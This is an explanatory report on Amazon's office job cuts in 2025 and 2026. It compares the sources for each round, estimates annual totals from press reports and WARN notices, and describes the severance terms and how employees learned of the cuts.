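# Amazon's 2026 office job cuts, its push for AI use and its removal of management layers

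## Who works in Amazon's offices, and what had it cut before 2026?

Amazon.com, Inc. is an American company based in Seattle that runs the online store of the same name and a large cloud computing business. It announced cuts of about 14,000 office jobs in October 2025 and about 16,000 more in January 2026. Smaller cuts followed through 2026, the latest on 1 December. Over the same period, Amazon pressed its office staff to use artificial intelligence (AI), removed layers of management and sharply raised its spending on data centers. Its executives have mostly attributed the cuts to bureaucracy and overly fast hiring. Some outside observers suspect that AI is the reason, either because it replaces staff or because the savings help pay for it.

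### The company and its headcount

Most Amazon employees do not work in an office. According to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), the company had about 1,576,000 full-time and part-time employees on 31 December 2025, excluding contractors and temporary staff. In its second-quarter results, Amazon (2026) put the number at 1,595,000 on 30 June 2026. A little over a fifth are corporate employees, who have office and technical jobs rather than jobs in warehouses, delivery or shops. Fortune (2025) put their number at about 350,000 in October 2025, and other outlets used the same figure.

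The current number of corporate employees is uncertain. The 350,000 figure is a round number from press reports, and Amazon's annual report gives only a total, with no split between offices and warehouses. Amazon also publishes the EEO-1 report, a yearly breakdown of its US workforce by job category that federal law requires of private employers. But in the edition for 2024 Amazon cautioned that the ten official categories differ in many ways from its own, and the report leaves out everyone who works abroad. Subtracting the 30,000 job cuts announced in October and January from 350,000 would give 320,000, but only if Amazon had hired nobody in the meantime, and it said both times that it would keep hiring in some areas.

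The company-wide total doesn't clearly show the office cuts either. It fell by only 1,000 between the end of December 2025 and the end of March 2026, the quarter in which Amazon announced the larger of its two big rounds of cuts, and then rose by 20,000 the next quarter. (A "round" is a set of cuts announced or confirmed at one time.) Many of the people cut in January may still have been on the payroll in March, since most of those in the United States had 90 days to look for another job inside the company. Even without that delay, ordinary changes in a workforce of 1.6 million are large enough to hide the loss of several thousand office jobs.

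Andy Jassy has run Amazon since July 2021, when he succeeded its founder, Jeff Bezos, who stayed on as executive chair. Jassy joined in 1997 and led the cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), from 2006 until his promotion. Matt Garman now heads AWS. Doug Herrington heads Stores, the division that runs the online shop and related retail services. Two other parts of the company appear often in the history of the cuts. Devices and Services makes Kindle readers, tablets and products that use the Alexa voice assistant. People Experience and Technology is Amazon's name for human resources. Its head, Beth Galetti, signed the messages that announced both big rounds of cuts.

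These divisions do not match the three segments in Amazon's accounts, which are North America, International and AWS, so outsiders cannot look up how a cut in Devices and Services, for example, affected that division's costs. The accounts do show that the company was not in financial trouble. Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $28.1 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $17.4 billion a year earlier. AWS accounted for less than a quarter of sales but more than 60% of that income.

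### Pandemic hiring and the cuts of 2022–23

Amazon hired quickly when shops closed in 2020 and customers moved online. Its total workforce grew from 798,000 at the end of 2019 to 1,608,000 at the end of 2021, according to a table compiled by Mortensen (2024). Most of this growth was in warehouses, though accounts of the layoffs often cite it as background. The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington state, reported that Amazon's US headcount nearly tripled in the three years after 2018. It attributed the increase largely to warehouse staff, who were needed first for one-day shipping and then for the surge in pandemic orders.

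Growth in Amazon's office workforce is harder to measure. Jassy told employees in November 2022 that the company had "hired rapidly the last several years". In the Reuters report *Amazon CEO says job cuts to exceed 18,000 roles*, Dastin and Kumar (2023) put the corporate workforce at roughly 300,000 in January 2023. They added that Amazon had recently doubled its ceiling on base pay to compete for talent.

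| Date | All employees | Corporate employees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 798,000 | no figure | Mortensen |
| End of 2020 | 1,298,000 | no figure | Mortensen |
| End of 2021 | 1,608,000 | no figure | Mortensen |
| January 2023 | more than 1.5 million | roughly 300,000 | Dastin and Kumar |
| October 2025 | about 1.56 million | about 350,000 | Fortune |
| End of 2025 | 1,576,000 | no figure | Amazon |
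| 30 June 2026 | 1,595,000 | no figure | Amazon |

Amazon now describes this as "over-hiring", but one former employee saw it differently. Matt McClain, who joined in 2020 to forecast how many employees the company would need and lost his job in October 2025, told the Seattle public radio station KUOW that Amazon had hired the people it needed at the time and later needed fewer (Nickelsburg, 2026, *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force*). Hiring, his own field, is an example, because a company that stops growing quickly needs far fewer recruiters, even if it was sensible to take them on.

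The reversal began in November 2022, when Amazon cut jobs in its devices and books businesses and offered some human resources staff money to leave voluntarily. Jassy blamed a difficult economy and the earlier hiring, and warned that the yearly planning process was not over. In early January 2023 he announced that the total, including the November cuts, would be just over 18,000 roles, most of them in Stores and human resources. Day and Soper (2023) of Bloomberg called it the largest job cut in Amazon's history up to then, and noted that it came amid slowing online sales and fear of a recession. Amazon announced another 9,000 cuts in March, which Fortune (2023) ranked as the second largest round. Jassy said these came later because some teams had not finished their planning in time for the January announcement.

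The two figures total 27,000 job cuts, or about 9% of the 300,000 corporate employees that Reuters had counted. Yet the press estimate of Amazon's corporate workforce was about 50,000 higher in October 2025 than in January 2023. If both estimates are right, Amazon must have added well over 70,000 corporate employees, net of other departures, in the two and a half years after these cuts. The estimates may also cover somewhat different groups of people, and Amazon's published accounts don't provide enough information to tell. Going by the available figures, though, the 2022–23 cuts did not shrink Amazon's office workforce for long.

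Devices, retail and human resources all lost jobs again in the autumn and winter of 2026. When Amazon (2026) announced the January 2026 round, Galetti gave almost the same reason for a second announcement as Jassy had in March 2023. She said many teams had completed their changes in October, and others had needed longer.

### The memo of June 2025

On 17 June 2025 Jassy sent employees a memo on generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. Amazon published it on its website the same day. Much of the memo describes Amazon's uses of AI, including a new version of Alexa, a shopping assistant, tools for sellers and advertisers, and better forecasts of demand in the warehouses. Jassy wrote that Amazon had built or was building more than 1,000 generative AI services and applications, and that this was a small fraction of what would come.

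Most of his reasons for wanting to go faster concerned AI agents, which he described as software that carries out tasks for a person, such as research, writing code or translating. He expected there to be billions of them, across every company. He said they would take over rote work and let employees begin almost any project from a more advanced starting point. He also thought AI would do a lot to help achieve his older ambition for Amazon to operate like "the world's largest start-up", with lean teams that move fast and own their decisions. Four months before the first big round of cuts, the memo had already linked the wish for a leaner organization to the push for AI.

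In a short passage near the end, Jassy wrote that as Amazon brought in more AI agents, it would need fewer people in some of today's jobs and more in other kinds. It was "hard to know exactly where this nets out over time", he wrote, but over the next few years "we expect that this will reduce our total corporate workforce" as the company gained efficiency from using AI extensively.

Jassy, the chief executive, told his own staff in writing that he expected their numbers to fall, but he qualified the forecast in ways that later accounts tended to omit. He gave no number and no date more specific than "the next few years". He was forecasting a net effect, with losses in some jobs and gains in others, and the forecast depended on efficiency gains that Amazon had yet to make. He also didn't announce any layoffs, and a workforce can shrink without them if a company leaves vacancies unfilled.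 *Amazon Layoffs*, a January 2026 article in the technology trade publication CRN, dropped the uncertainty and said in one of its headings that AI "will" reduce the workforce.

Directly after the forecast, he told employees to be curious about AI, take training, attend workshops, and use and experiment with the technology whenever they could. He also told them to work out with their teams how to get more done with "scrappier" groups, and recalled the lean teams of his first years at the company. He wrote that people who embraced the change and became conversant in AI would be "well-positioned to have high impact". He set no target for AI use and did not write that those who held back would lose their jobs, but an employee could easily read the advice in light of the forecast.

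### October 2025

Four months later, on 28 October, Galetti told staff in a message also posted on Amazon's site that the company would cut about 14,000 of its 350,000 corporate roles, or about 4%. She presented the cuts as continuing work Jassy began in 2024 to reduce management layers and bureaucracy, and as a way to move resources to the company's "biggest bets". Most of those affected would have 90 days to look for another job at Amazon, and recruiters would favor internal candidates. People who found nothing, or did not want to look, would get severance pay, help finding work elsewhere and health insurance benefits. Galetti also warned that the company expected to find more places to remove layers in 2026, while still hiring in areas it considered strategic.

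She wrote that reductions in some areas and hiring in others would add up to an "overall reduction" of 14,000 jobs. Taken literally, this is a net figure, so more than 14,000 people may have received notice, but news reports treated it as the number of people laid off.

Galetti mentioned AI in the message, but in a different role from the one it had in June. Anticipating the question of why a company that was doing well should cut jobs, she wrote that AI allowed companies to innovate much faster than before and that Amazon had to be leaner to keep up. She did not write that AI had taken over the work of the people who were leaving. Jassy went further shortly afterwards, when Amazon reported its quarterly results. In remarks quoted by CRN, he said the cuts were not really financially driven and "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", which left open the possibility that the forecast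 in his memo would come true later. He gave culture as the reason for the cuts.

### How a layoff becomes public

Unusually, Amazon itself gave a number for the October round. For many cuts it does not, and the figures that circulate then come from several kinds of sources, which differ a good deal in what they can establish.

A **company statement** is the strongest evidence that a cut took place and of the company's stated reasons, but it may not give a total. After the cuts of 1 December 2026, Amazon spokesperson Brad Glasser said only that the company had adjusted parts of its teams in particular businesses. The numbers came from **press reports based on unnamed sources** and were only estimates. EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026) recounted two that could both be correct. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters the number was fewer than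 1,000, and GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported a few hundred.

Such reports can also appear before the company announces cuts. Dabo (2025) noted that, before Galetti's message in October 2025, there had been reports that as many as 30,000 corporate roles were under review. Amazon then announced fewer than half that many cuts, and the reports looked exaggerated until the second round in January brought the total to about 30,000. Nickelsburg therefore described the January cuts as part two of a single layoff.

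A **leaked message** is an internal email, chat post or screenshot that an employee passes to a reporter. It can show managers' exact words, and it sometimes comes out before any announcement. But it often concerns one team, so readers have to guess how far it applies to the rest of the company.

The last source is the **WARN notice**, a legal document required by the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988. An employer with 100 or more employees must give 60 days' written notice before it closes a site and cuts 50 or more jobs there, or before it carries out a mass layoff. The act defines a mass layoff as the loss of at least 500 jobs at one site, or of 50 to 499 if they make up at least a third of the workforce there. The employer sends the notice to the workers or their union, to the state and to the local government, and many states post the notices online. Some states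 have stricter rules; New York, for example, requires 90 days' notice.

WARN notices are useful because the employer itself reports how many jobs it is cutting, where and when, but the numbers are local. The federal law covers only jobs in the United States and applies its thresholds site by site, so a company can cut a few hundred people across many offices without having to file a notice. Employers also send the notices before the jobs end, and some of the people covered may still find other work inside the company.

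Large rounds of job cuts also appear in Amazon's accounts, usually months later. In the *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025, Amazon recorded about $2.7 billion in estimated severance costs, mainly for planned job cuts. It had recorded $1.8 billion of that in the third quarter, which ended four weeks before Galetti wrote to staff.

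## Which office jobs did Amazon cut in 2026?

In January 2026, Amazon made one very large round of office job cuts, followed by at least five much smaller ones between March and December. It announced the January round and its size. It confirmed the smaller rounds to reporters but gave no totals, so most information about their size comes from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters.

### January: about 16,000 jobs

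Some AWS employees learned of the January round late on Tuesday 27 January, the evening before Amazon announced it. Colleen Aubrey, a senior vice president at AWS, emailed them a meeting invitation that referred to a message from Galetti they had not yet received. *Amazon confirms 16,000 job cuts, including to AWS* (Sayer, 2026) described the invitation as an error and noted that staff had widely expected the cuts. The German broadcaster DW reported that the email also appeared to call the layoff plan "Project Dawn".

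Galetti sent her message on Wednesday 28 January, and Amazon posted it on its website the same day. She wrote that the reductions would affect about 16,000 roles "across Amazon". Because she mentioned continued hiring separately, this is probably a count of the jobs cut, unlike her net figure for October 2025. GeekWire's *Amazon confirms 16000 more job cuts* and other news reports described the roles as corporate, but she did not.

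Galetti named no divisions or countries. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted the omission in *Amazon cuts about 16,000 corporate jobs in the latest round of layoffs* (2026), and Amazon declined to name the departments when a reporter asked, according to the trade publication HR Dive. The cuts reached beyond the United States. GeekWire called them global, and Galetti wrote that the time employees had to find another job inside the company would vary by country.

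In December, Human Resources Director's *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the January cuts included jobs in retail, devices and artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means a hypothetical AI as capable as a person in all areas, but at Amazon it is the name of a group that builds large AI models. The early invitation suggests that AWS lost jobs too. None of these reports divides the 16,000 among the divisions, so it is unclear which lost the most.

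The Philadelphia Inquirer called the January round Amazon's biggest since 2023, while GeekWire combined it with October's and called the total the largest workforce reduction in the company's history. Both descriptions are defensible, because the January cuts were smaller than the 18,000 that Jassy announced in January 2023, but the two recent rounds together exceed the 27,000 jobs cut in 2022–23.

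Galetti anticipated that employees would ask whether this was "a new rhythm", with broad cuts every few months. "That's not our plan," she wrote. She added that every team would keep evaluating its speed, ownership of its work and capacity to invent, and would "make adjustments as appropriate", as Amazon teams always had. HR Dive took this to mean the company had not ruled out further cuts.

Her answer gave employees no reason to think their own team was safe, and both parts of it remained true through early December. Amazon had announced no other company-wide round by then, but individual divisions kept cutting jobs, and three of the five smaller rounds came within eight weeks in the autumn.

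### March and July: robotics and AI models

Five weeks later, on Tuesday 3 March, Amazon confirmed the first of the smaller rounds, which cut staff in its robotics unit. The unit designs robots and other automated equipment, mainly for warehouses. Business Insider had reported the cuts first. In *Amazon cuts more jobs; this time in robotics unit*, Bensinger (2026) wrote for Reuters that they affected at least 100 office jobs, according to two people familiar with the matter. This figure is a minimum, while the Reuters figures for the later rounds are maximums.

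Amazon gave no number. It said it regularly reviewed its organizations to make sure teams were "best set up to innovate and deliver for our customers". Bensinger noted that in January Amazon had stopped developing Blue Jay, a system with several robotic arms that could pick up multiple items at once in a small space, which it had shown at an event the previous October. Ending such a project could leave engineers without work, but Bensinger did not report that it caused the layoffs.

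The next documented round was in the AGI group, which had already lost jobs in January. On 22 July, about a week before Amazon's second-quarter results, the company told CRN that it was "eliminating some roles" in parts of the group. Amazon did not disclose how many (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*), and no estimate from an unnamed source is available. The statement mentioned terms for US employees, so at least some of the jobs were in the United States.

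Amazon gave a fuller explanation than it had in March. A spokesperson said that building large AI models remained one of the company's most important projects, and that in a fast-moving field it was concentrating on the work that mattered most to customers and would keep investing in it. By this account, Amazon was choosing among AI projects and was still as committed to AI overall. Outsiders cannot check how large the change was without a number or a list of the teams.

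### October: Stores, then Devices and Services

Amazon confirmed cuts in its Stores division on Wednesday 7 October, the second and last day of Prime Big Deal Days, one of its busiest shopping events. Business Insider again reported the cuts first. Reuters' *Amazon Makes Fresh Job Cuts, Mainly in Retail Division* (2026) put the number at fewer than 1,000, citing one person familiar with the matter, while Amazon said only that the number was small. The cuts affected employees in the United States, India and the United Kingdom.

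Some of the people affected shared posts with Reuters from Slack, which Amazon uses for internal chat. The posts suggested that the cuts affected several parts of Stores, including customer service and the teams that serve outside sellers. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*, reported cuts in retail engineering too. Amazon's spokesperson said the company had "adjusted parts of our Stores business" because the new structure would help it deliver on its priorities.

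Three weeks later, on 28 October, Amazon cut jobs in Devices and Services, exactly a year after Galetti announced the 14,000 cuts of 2025. Employees received text messages and emails early in the morning, which Reuters described as the company's custom. In one message, Cherie Robinson, a human resources vice president for the division, told staff that "a thorough review of our structure" had led to the cuts.

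Amazon confirmed the round after Reuters asked about it. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that it affected no more than 250 jobs, mainly in software development (*Amazon cuts more jobs, in devices unit, after flurry of product rollouts*, Reuters via Tuoi Tre News, 2026). A spokesperson said the cuts would help the devices division work more efficiently and fit its staffing to its product plans. Amazon had released new Kindle readers and tablets in the preceding weeks, and it announced an Alexa alarm clock and a photo frame on the day of the layoffs. The reports do not identify the countries affected, and Kanchwala's *Amazon Lays Off About 250 Employees In Devices & Services Unit* describes the effect on India as unclear.

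Later reports made the Stores cuts sound larger without citing new evidence. Reuters' source had said "fewer than 1,000", which sets only an upper limit. The next day's headline in Sinkewicz (2026) was *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division*. By the end of the month, the Reuters story on the devices cuts gave the number as "about 1,000", as did Kanchwala. Bishop's "hundreds" fits the original wording better, and the true number could be well below 1,000.

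### December: books, Kindle, Amazon Business and human resources

The latest round came on 1 December, during re:Invent, the annual AWS conference in Las Vegas. Reuters, again citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that it affected fewer than 1,000 people. It named the units as books, Kindle, human resources and Amazon Business, which sells to companies. None of these is part of AWS. As in late October, Amazon confirmed the cuts after Reuters asked about them.

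Other outlets described the affected areas more broadly. Amazon told KIRO 7 that most of the cuts were in retail, e-commerce and human resources (*Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees*, 2026). EconoTimes cited a GeekWire report that placed the cuts in Stores and human resources. These accounts largely agree, since Amazon's book and business sales are part of its retail operation.

*Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again* (James, 2026) has the best available detail on the size of the cuts. It reported about 300 in Stores, in addition to those in human resources. That fits both GeekWire's "few hundred" and Reuters' upper limit, and suggests a total nearer the low end of the range. *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units* (Betz, 2026) and *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across company after 16,000 layoffs earlier this year* (Hindustan Times, 2026) also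 gave "fewer than 1,000". They appear to have taken that figure from Reuters, in which case they add no independent support.

The cuts reportedly included the entire engineering team at Goodreads, Amazon's book review website. *Is this the beginning of the end for Goodreads?* (Felapton, 2026) quotes this claim from the trade publication Publishers Marketplace, which attributed it to a post by Stephanie Frey, an engineering manager. A named manager is better placed to know than an anonymous commenter, and the claim is consistent with cuts in the books business. But it comes from a single post, and Amazon has published no breakdown by unit to check it against. Even if the claim is correct, it does not establish that Amazon plans to close the site, which was Felapton's question.

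Amazon said that "this structure will better enable us to deliver on our priorities", almost the same words it had used to explain the Stores cuts in October. Glasser, the spokesperson, also told KIRO 7 that the company always looks at whether its teams are set up to move fast and innovate for customers, much as it had said about robotics in March. These statements could apply to nearly any reorganization, so they explain little about why Amazon chose these teams.

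Reporters often noted the awkward timing of the autumn rounds. Human Resources Director, citing Reuters, reported that about 60,000 people were expected at re:Invent, at roughly $2,500 each, and that the entertainment included a set by the Eagles. The overlap may mean little, because Amazon has so many sales, product launches and conferences in the autumn that a layoff in those months is likely to fall close to one.

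### Cuts outside the reported rounds

Reuters described the October cuts in Stores as the latest in "a series of small reductions" since January. That series includes the robotics and AGI rounds, and there may have been others. Amazon disclosed the smaller cuts mainly by answering reporters' questions, so a cut that no reporter heard about could easily stay out of the news. If it was also too small or too spread out to require a WARN notice, it might leave no public record. In the March article, Bensinger mentioned several minor cuts over the previous year, in areas including podcasts and public relations.

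Amazon also cut jobs between its larger rounds of layoffs. In a Washington state filing in December 2025, it disclosed that it would lay off 84 people in Seattle and Bellevue, with their jobs ending between 2 and 23 February 2026. Outlook Business reported that these cuts were separate from the 14,000 announced that October and resulted from decisions by individual businesses within Amazon.

The second filing, a WARN notice dated 2 November 2026, covered 95 jobs in Seattle, Bellevue, Redmond, Sumner and Pasco, as well as some remote workers. The jobs were to end between 7 December 2026 and 25 January 2027. Amazon said they were part of cuts it had already announced, so adding them to the year's rounds could count the same people twice.

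It is less clear which announcement Amazon meant. According to KIRO 7, Amazon stated in the notice that it had given employees at least 90 days' warning. If so, those due to leave on 7 December were told by 8 September, a month before the Stores round. Some of the 95 therefore seem to have lost their jobs in an earlier round, or in a small cut that drew no attention at the time.

The table lists the rounds that Amazon has confirmed and leaves out both filings.

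| Date | Units named | Countries named | Jobs cut | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Retail, devices and AGI; probably AWS | Worldwide | About 16,000 | Amazon |
| 3 March | Robotics | None | At least 100 | Two unnamed people, in Bensinger |
| 22 July | AGI | United States | Not disclosed | None |
| 7 October | Mainly Stores | United States, India, United Kingdom | Fewer than 1,000 | One unnamed person, in Reuters |
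| 28 October | Devices and Services | None | No more than 250 | One unnamed person, in Tuoi Tre News |
| 1 December | Books, Kindle, Amazon Business, human resources | None | Fewer than 1,000, including about 300 in Stores | One unnamed person, in Human Resources Director; Stores figure from James |

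## How many jobs is that in total?

Amazon cut roughly 17,000 to 18,500 office jobs in 2026, counting the rounds and state filings known by early December. About 16,000 of those cuts came in January. Amazon has published no total for the year, so outsiders have calculated their own, often counting different things.

### The figure of 17,250

The most widely repeated total is about 17,250 jobs. Free Press Journal's *How Many Employees Has Amazon Laid Off This Year?* (2026), published the day after the devices cuts, adds up 16,000 jobs in January, about 1,000 in Stores and about 250 in Devices and Services. The article also lists a fourth round of fewer than 1,000 jobs "earlier this year", which Amazon had described only as small. That round matches the October cuts in Stores, so the article probably lists one round twice, though its total counts it only once.

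The article calls 17,250 a floor because Amazon publishes no running total and smaller cuts may be missing. The sum leaves out the robotics cuts in March, which affected at least 100 jobs, and the AGI cuts in July, for which no number is available.

But the Stores and devices figures in the sum are upper limits. If Stores lost 300 jobs, for example, the three rounds would total at most 16,550, and the missing cuts would have to add another 700 to reach 17,250. That figure was a fair estimate in late October, but the true total could have been lower.

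Free Press Journal also cites RationalFX, which tracks technology layoffs and had counted 16,600 Amazon job cuts by June. The January and robotics rounds account for 16,100 of these. The other 500 may be small cuts that drew little attention, but they are hard to add to other totals without a breakdown.

### The total with December and the smaller cuts

With the December round included, the same method gives 18,250 jobs: 16,000 in January, 1,000 in Stores, 250 in devices and 1,000 in December. Adding the robotics cuts raises the total to at least 18,350. The result is probably too high, because it uses the upper limit for all three autumn rounds.

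A more cautious count uses the lower press estimates. Bishop reported "hundreds" of cuts in Stores in October, which means at least 200. For December, James reported about 300, which could cover Stores alone or the whole round. The cautious count uses 300 for the whole round because *亚马逊零售再裁300岗位 优化架构聚焦创新提效* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, gives that number for Stores and human resources together. For devices it uses 250, since nobody has reported a lower number and the Reuters story in Tuoi Tre News also gives "about 250".

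The usual totals omit some of Amazon's cuts. In May it cut jobs in Selling Partner Services, which supports the outside merchants on its site. It told the trade publication Retail Insight Network that the cuts affected a "small number" of employees (Vimal, 2026). Amazon also cut 57 tech jobs in Washington state, and the affected employees learned of their layoffs in May and early June (GeekWire, *Filing shows Amazon cut 57 tech jobs in Washington state*). A further notice, reported on 31 August, covered 121 office and warehouse jobs (Schlosser, 2026, *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs*). At least 49 of these were office jobs, all in one building in Bellevue.

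The 57 jobs show how easily small cuts can go unnoticed. Amazon's spokesperson told GeekWire that a few businesses had made small changes, most affecting fewer than five employees. The cuts became public because Washington requires a notice when a company lays off more than 50 people in the state within 30 days, even if they work at different sites. The federal thresholds alone would probably not have required a notice.

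The 95 jobs in the November Washington notice don't add to the total, because a spokesperson confirmed to Bishop (2026), in *Filing*, that they were part of the retail cuts Amazon had already made. The Daily Chronicle's *More Amazon layoffs in Washington state, as 95 workers are cut* (2026) also links them to the cuts confirmed in early October, although the first departure dates seem too early for that round.

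| Cut in 2026 | Cautious count | Higher count |
|---|---|---|
| January round | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Robotics, March | 100 | 100 or more |
| Selling Partner Services, May | no figure | no figure |
| Washington notice, May and June | 57 | 57 |
| AGI, July | no figure | no figure |
| Washington notice, August | 49 | up to 121 |
| Stores, October | 200 | under 1,000 |
| Devices and Services, October | 250 | 250 |
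| December round | 300 | under 1,000 |
| **Sum** | **16,956** | **about 18,500** |

Amazon's January figure is approximate. If the company rounded it to the nearest thousand, either total could be up to 500 too high or too low, which is more than the robotics and devices cuts combined. The cuts with no figure could also push the total above the higher count. On either count, Amazon cut about 5% of the roughly 336,000 corporate jobs that would have remained after October 2025.

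The 16,000 January cuts may also include some shop jobs. The day before Galetti's message, Amazon announced that it would close 72 Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh shops (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If her figure included shop employees, the office total would be thousands lower. It probably didn't, because Amazon announced the closures separately and *Amazon confirms 16,000 more corporate job cuts* (Soper and Bishop, 2026) describes all 16,000 as corporate employees.

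### The totals of 30,000 and 57,000

The total of 30,000 covers the cuts of October 2025 and January 2026, so nearly half of them were in 2025, and it excludes later cuts. More than 30,000 people may have received notice in the two rounds, because the October figure was apparently the number of jobs cut minus new hiring. Adding the later cuts and 84 job cuts in Washington that Amazon disclosed in December 2025 brings the total since October 2025 to between about 31,000 and 32,600.

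Amazon has cut more than 57,000 corporate roles since late 2022, according to TechSpot's *Amazon's latest round of layoffs hits its robotics unit*. That matches the 27,000 cuts of 2022–23 plus the 30,000. Adding the smaller cuts since October 2025 brings the total to between 58,000 and 60,000, not counting any small rounds in 2024 and most of 2025.

### Why WARN notices give different totals

The website WARNTracker collects the layoff notices that employers file with US states. In May 2026, its Amazon entries dated 2026 totaled 20,582 jobs. This already exceeded the higher count for the whole year, months before the autumn rounds, even though WARN notices cover only the United States and miss many small cuts.

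Totals for 2026 differ partly because trackers date layoffs differently. WARNTracker lists a layoff under the day the jobs end, which in Amazon's large rounds was usually 90 days after the notice. It therefore lists the cuts of 28 October 2025 under 26 January 2026, as 6,834 jobs. LayoffCheck, another tracking site, dates the California notices for the same cuts to October. The 84 Washington jobs can also be counted in either year, because Layofftracker gives a notice date of 13 December 2025 and a departure date of 2 February 2026.

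The 6,834 also seems to include an error, because its 4,606 jobs in Washington are exactly twice the 2,303 that GeekWire reports for the October round there. WARNTracker probably counted the same notice twice. Without the duplicate, the entry would be 4,531.

The largest entry lists 10,973 jobs at 50 locations under 28 April 2026, 90 days after Galetti's January message. Amazon was also closing its Fresh and Go shops at the time and kept their employees on the payroll until the same day, so the entry is not the same as the US part of the 16,000. The California and New York notices on LayoffCheck list permanent closures separately from other layoffs, which makes it possible to work out much of what the entry contains.

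| Jobs ending on or around 28 April 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| 22 site closures in California | 3,855 |
| Two site closures in New York state | 115 |
| Office cuts in California | 1,024 |
| Office cuts in New York City | 135 |
| Cuts in Washington from the January round | 2,198 |
| Not identified | 3,646 |
| **WARNTracker's total** | **10,973** |

The California closures affected between 131 and 215 people each and were almost certainly Amazon Fresh shops. They and the two New York closures make up 36% of the entry. The Washington number comes from GeekWire, which dates those layoffs to February, so one set of cuts can appear under January, February or April depending on the source. This breakdown assumes that most of the Washington jobs ended on 28 April, as those in California did.

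The 3,646 unidentified jobs probably include more shop employees. A GeekWire headline put the Fresh and Go closures in Washington at about 400 jobs, and Amazon closed shops in other states too. Some of the rest could be another double count of Washington jobs. The identifiable office cuts total 3,357, about a fifth of the 16,000. The other office cuts were in other states, abroad or at sites where Amazon didn't have to give notice.

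Other entries are unrelated to the office cuts, including one for 542 jobs at a site in Lancaster, New York, that LayoffCheck lists as a permanent closure. LayoffCheck also counts some people twice in its total of 65,656 Amazon layoffs between April 2022 and March 2026. It includes the 16,000 from Amazon's announcement, then adds the California and New York notices for some of the same people.

WARN notices are more useful for a single state. The two big rounds eliminated 4,501 jobs in Washington, 15% of the 30,000 cut companywide. According to KIRO 7, the state had about 65,000 of Amazon's roughly 350,000 corporate employees before the 2025 layoffs, about 19%. Amazon therefore cut about 7% of its office jobs in Washington, its home state, compared with nearly 9% across the company.

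### Jobs cut and the change in headcount

These totals don't measure how much Amazon's office workforce shrank, because some of the people found other jobs inside the company and Amazon kept hiring. Its total workforce grew by 19,000 between the end of 2025 and 30 June 2026, even though the 90 days had ended by then for most of the Americans cut in January. If all 16,000 had left, Amazon must have added about 35,000 other people, besides replacing those who left for other reasons. Many of them may have been warehouse employees, so the office workforce could still have shrunk by most of the 16,000. If many were office employees instead, it shrank by far less.

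Severance charges indicate the rough scale of the cuts but not the number of jobs. Companies generally record severance costs once the payments are probable and they can estimate the amount, so a charge can come before the layoffs. Most of Amazon's $2.7 billion in severance charges for 2025 came before the layoffs they covered.

It is therefore unclear how many of the January cuts the $2.7 billion charge for 2025 covers. The charge works out to about $193,000 per job if it covers only the 14,000 October cuts, or $90,000 if it covers all 30,000. Amazon did not divide the charge by round or publish an average payment, so neither figure can be checked.

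## What happened to the people who were cut, and how did employees respond?

Amazon told employees about the January cuts by email, and those who lost their jobs stopped work the same day. Most of those in the United States stayed on the payroll during the 90 days they had to look for another job at Amazon. Amazon does not appear to have published figures on what happened to them after that.

### How employees found out

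One employee said that a text message arrived at 3 a.m. during Amazon's October 2025 layoffs, with advice to check email before coming to the office (Business Today, 2025).

On a Tuesday evening in January, Colleen Aubrey of AWS sent a meeting invitation too early. It stated that affected colleagues in the United States, Canada and Costa Rica had already been notified, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Sends Premature Layoff Email to Workers Fearing Big Cuts* (2026). Amazon canceled the meeting, but the individual emails did not begin to arrive until Wednesday morning. Until then, employees who had seen the invitation knew that cuts were coming but not whether they would lose their own jobs.

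Oneindia's *Amazon Sends Layoffs Email, 16,000 Jobs Cut Across US, UK And India* printed the full text of the email, which Beth Galetti signed. She told recipients that, after a review of the organization and its priorities, "your role is being eliminated," and that their employment would end after a notification period. They no longer had to do any work for Amazon. The company had already restricted their badges, so anyone who was in an office could ask security staff for help leaving the building.

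From their own devices, they could still use internal email, the chat and meeting program Chime, and A to Z, Amazon's human resources portal. Galetti asked them to keep their YubiKey, a small device for logging in securely, because Amazon would mainly contact them by email. Formal paperwork was to follow by the end of the day, along with an invitation to discuss the details with a manager or someone from human resources.

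### Ninety days' pay, then severance

Employees received full pay and benefits during the 90 days, a longer period than the 60 days' notice that US law requires. Amazon stated in its Washington state filing, quoted in Dailyfly's *Nearly 2,200 Seattle-area jobs included in latest round of Amazon corporate layoffs*, that anyone who accepted another job at the company before their departure date would stay employed.

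GeekWire reported from the same filing that the Washington departures began on 28 April, when the 90 days ended, and continued until late June. Some employees therefore had more than 90 days or received their notice later than others.

In October 2025, Amazon promised that its recruiters would favor internal candidates. Its January message did not repeat that promise, although recruiters may still have done so.

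Severance pay depended on length of service, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Confirms 16,000 Layoffs Following Accidental Email*. It also seems to have been capped. The American Bazaar (2026) quoted an anonymous Reddit user who lost their job in May after more than nine years and described the package as not bad, since they were close to the cap. The post is weak evidence for the exact terms and does not give the amount.

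The January package offered the same kinds of job search help and health insurance benefits as in October, plus 12 months of free access to AWS Skill Builder, Amazon's online training in cloud computing. EconoTimes, citing GeekWire, listed similar support for the December round, with terms that varied by location.

### Terms outside the United States

Employees in the United Kingdom and India also received notices promising 90 days of pay and benefits, according to Mediaweek's *Amazon axes 16,000 corporate roles worldwide* (2026), citing Business Insider. In a memo quoted in CRN's *AWS Layoffs Hit US And Canada Employees As Amazon Sheds 16,000 Jobs*, two AWS executives wrote that the company had finished notifying affected staff in the United States and Canada. Elsewhere, they wrote, it was following local processes, which could take longer and could include consulting employee representatives.

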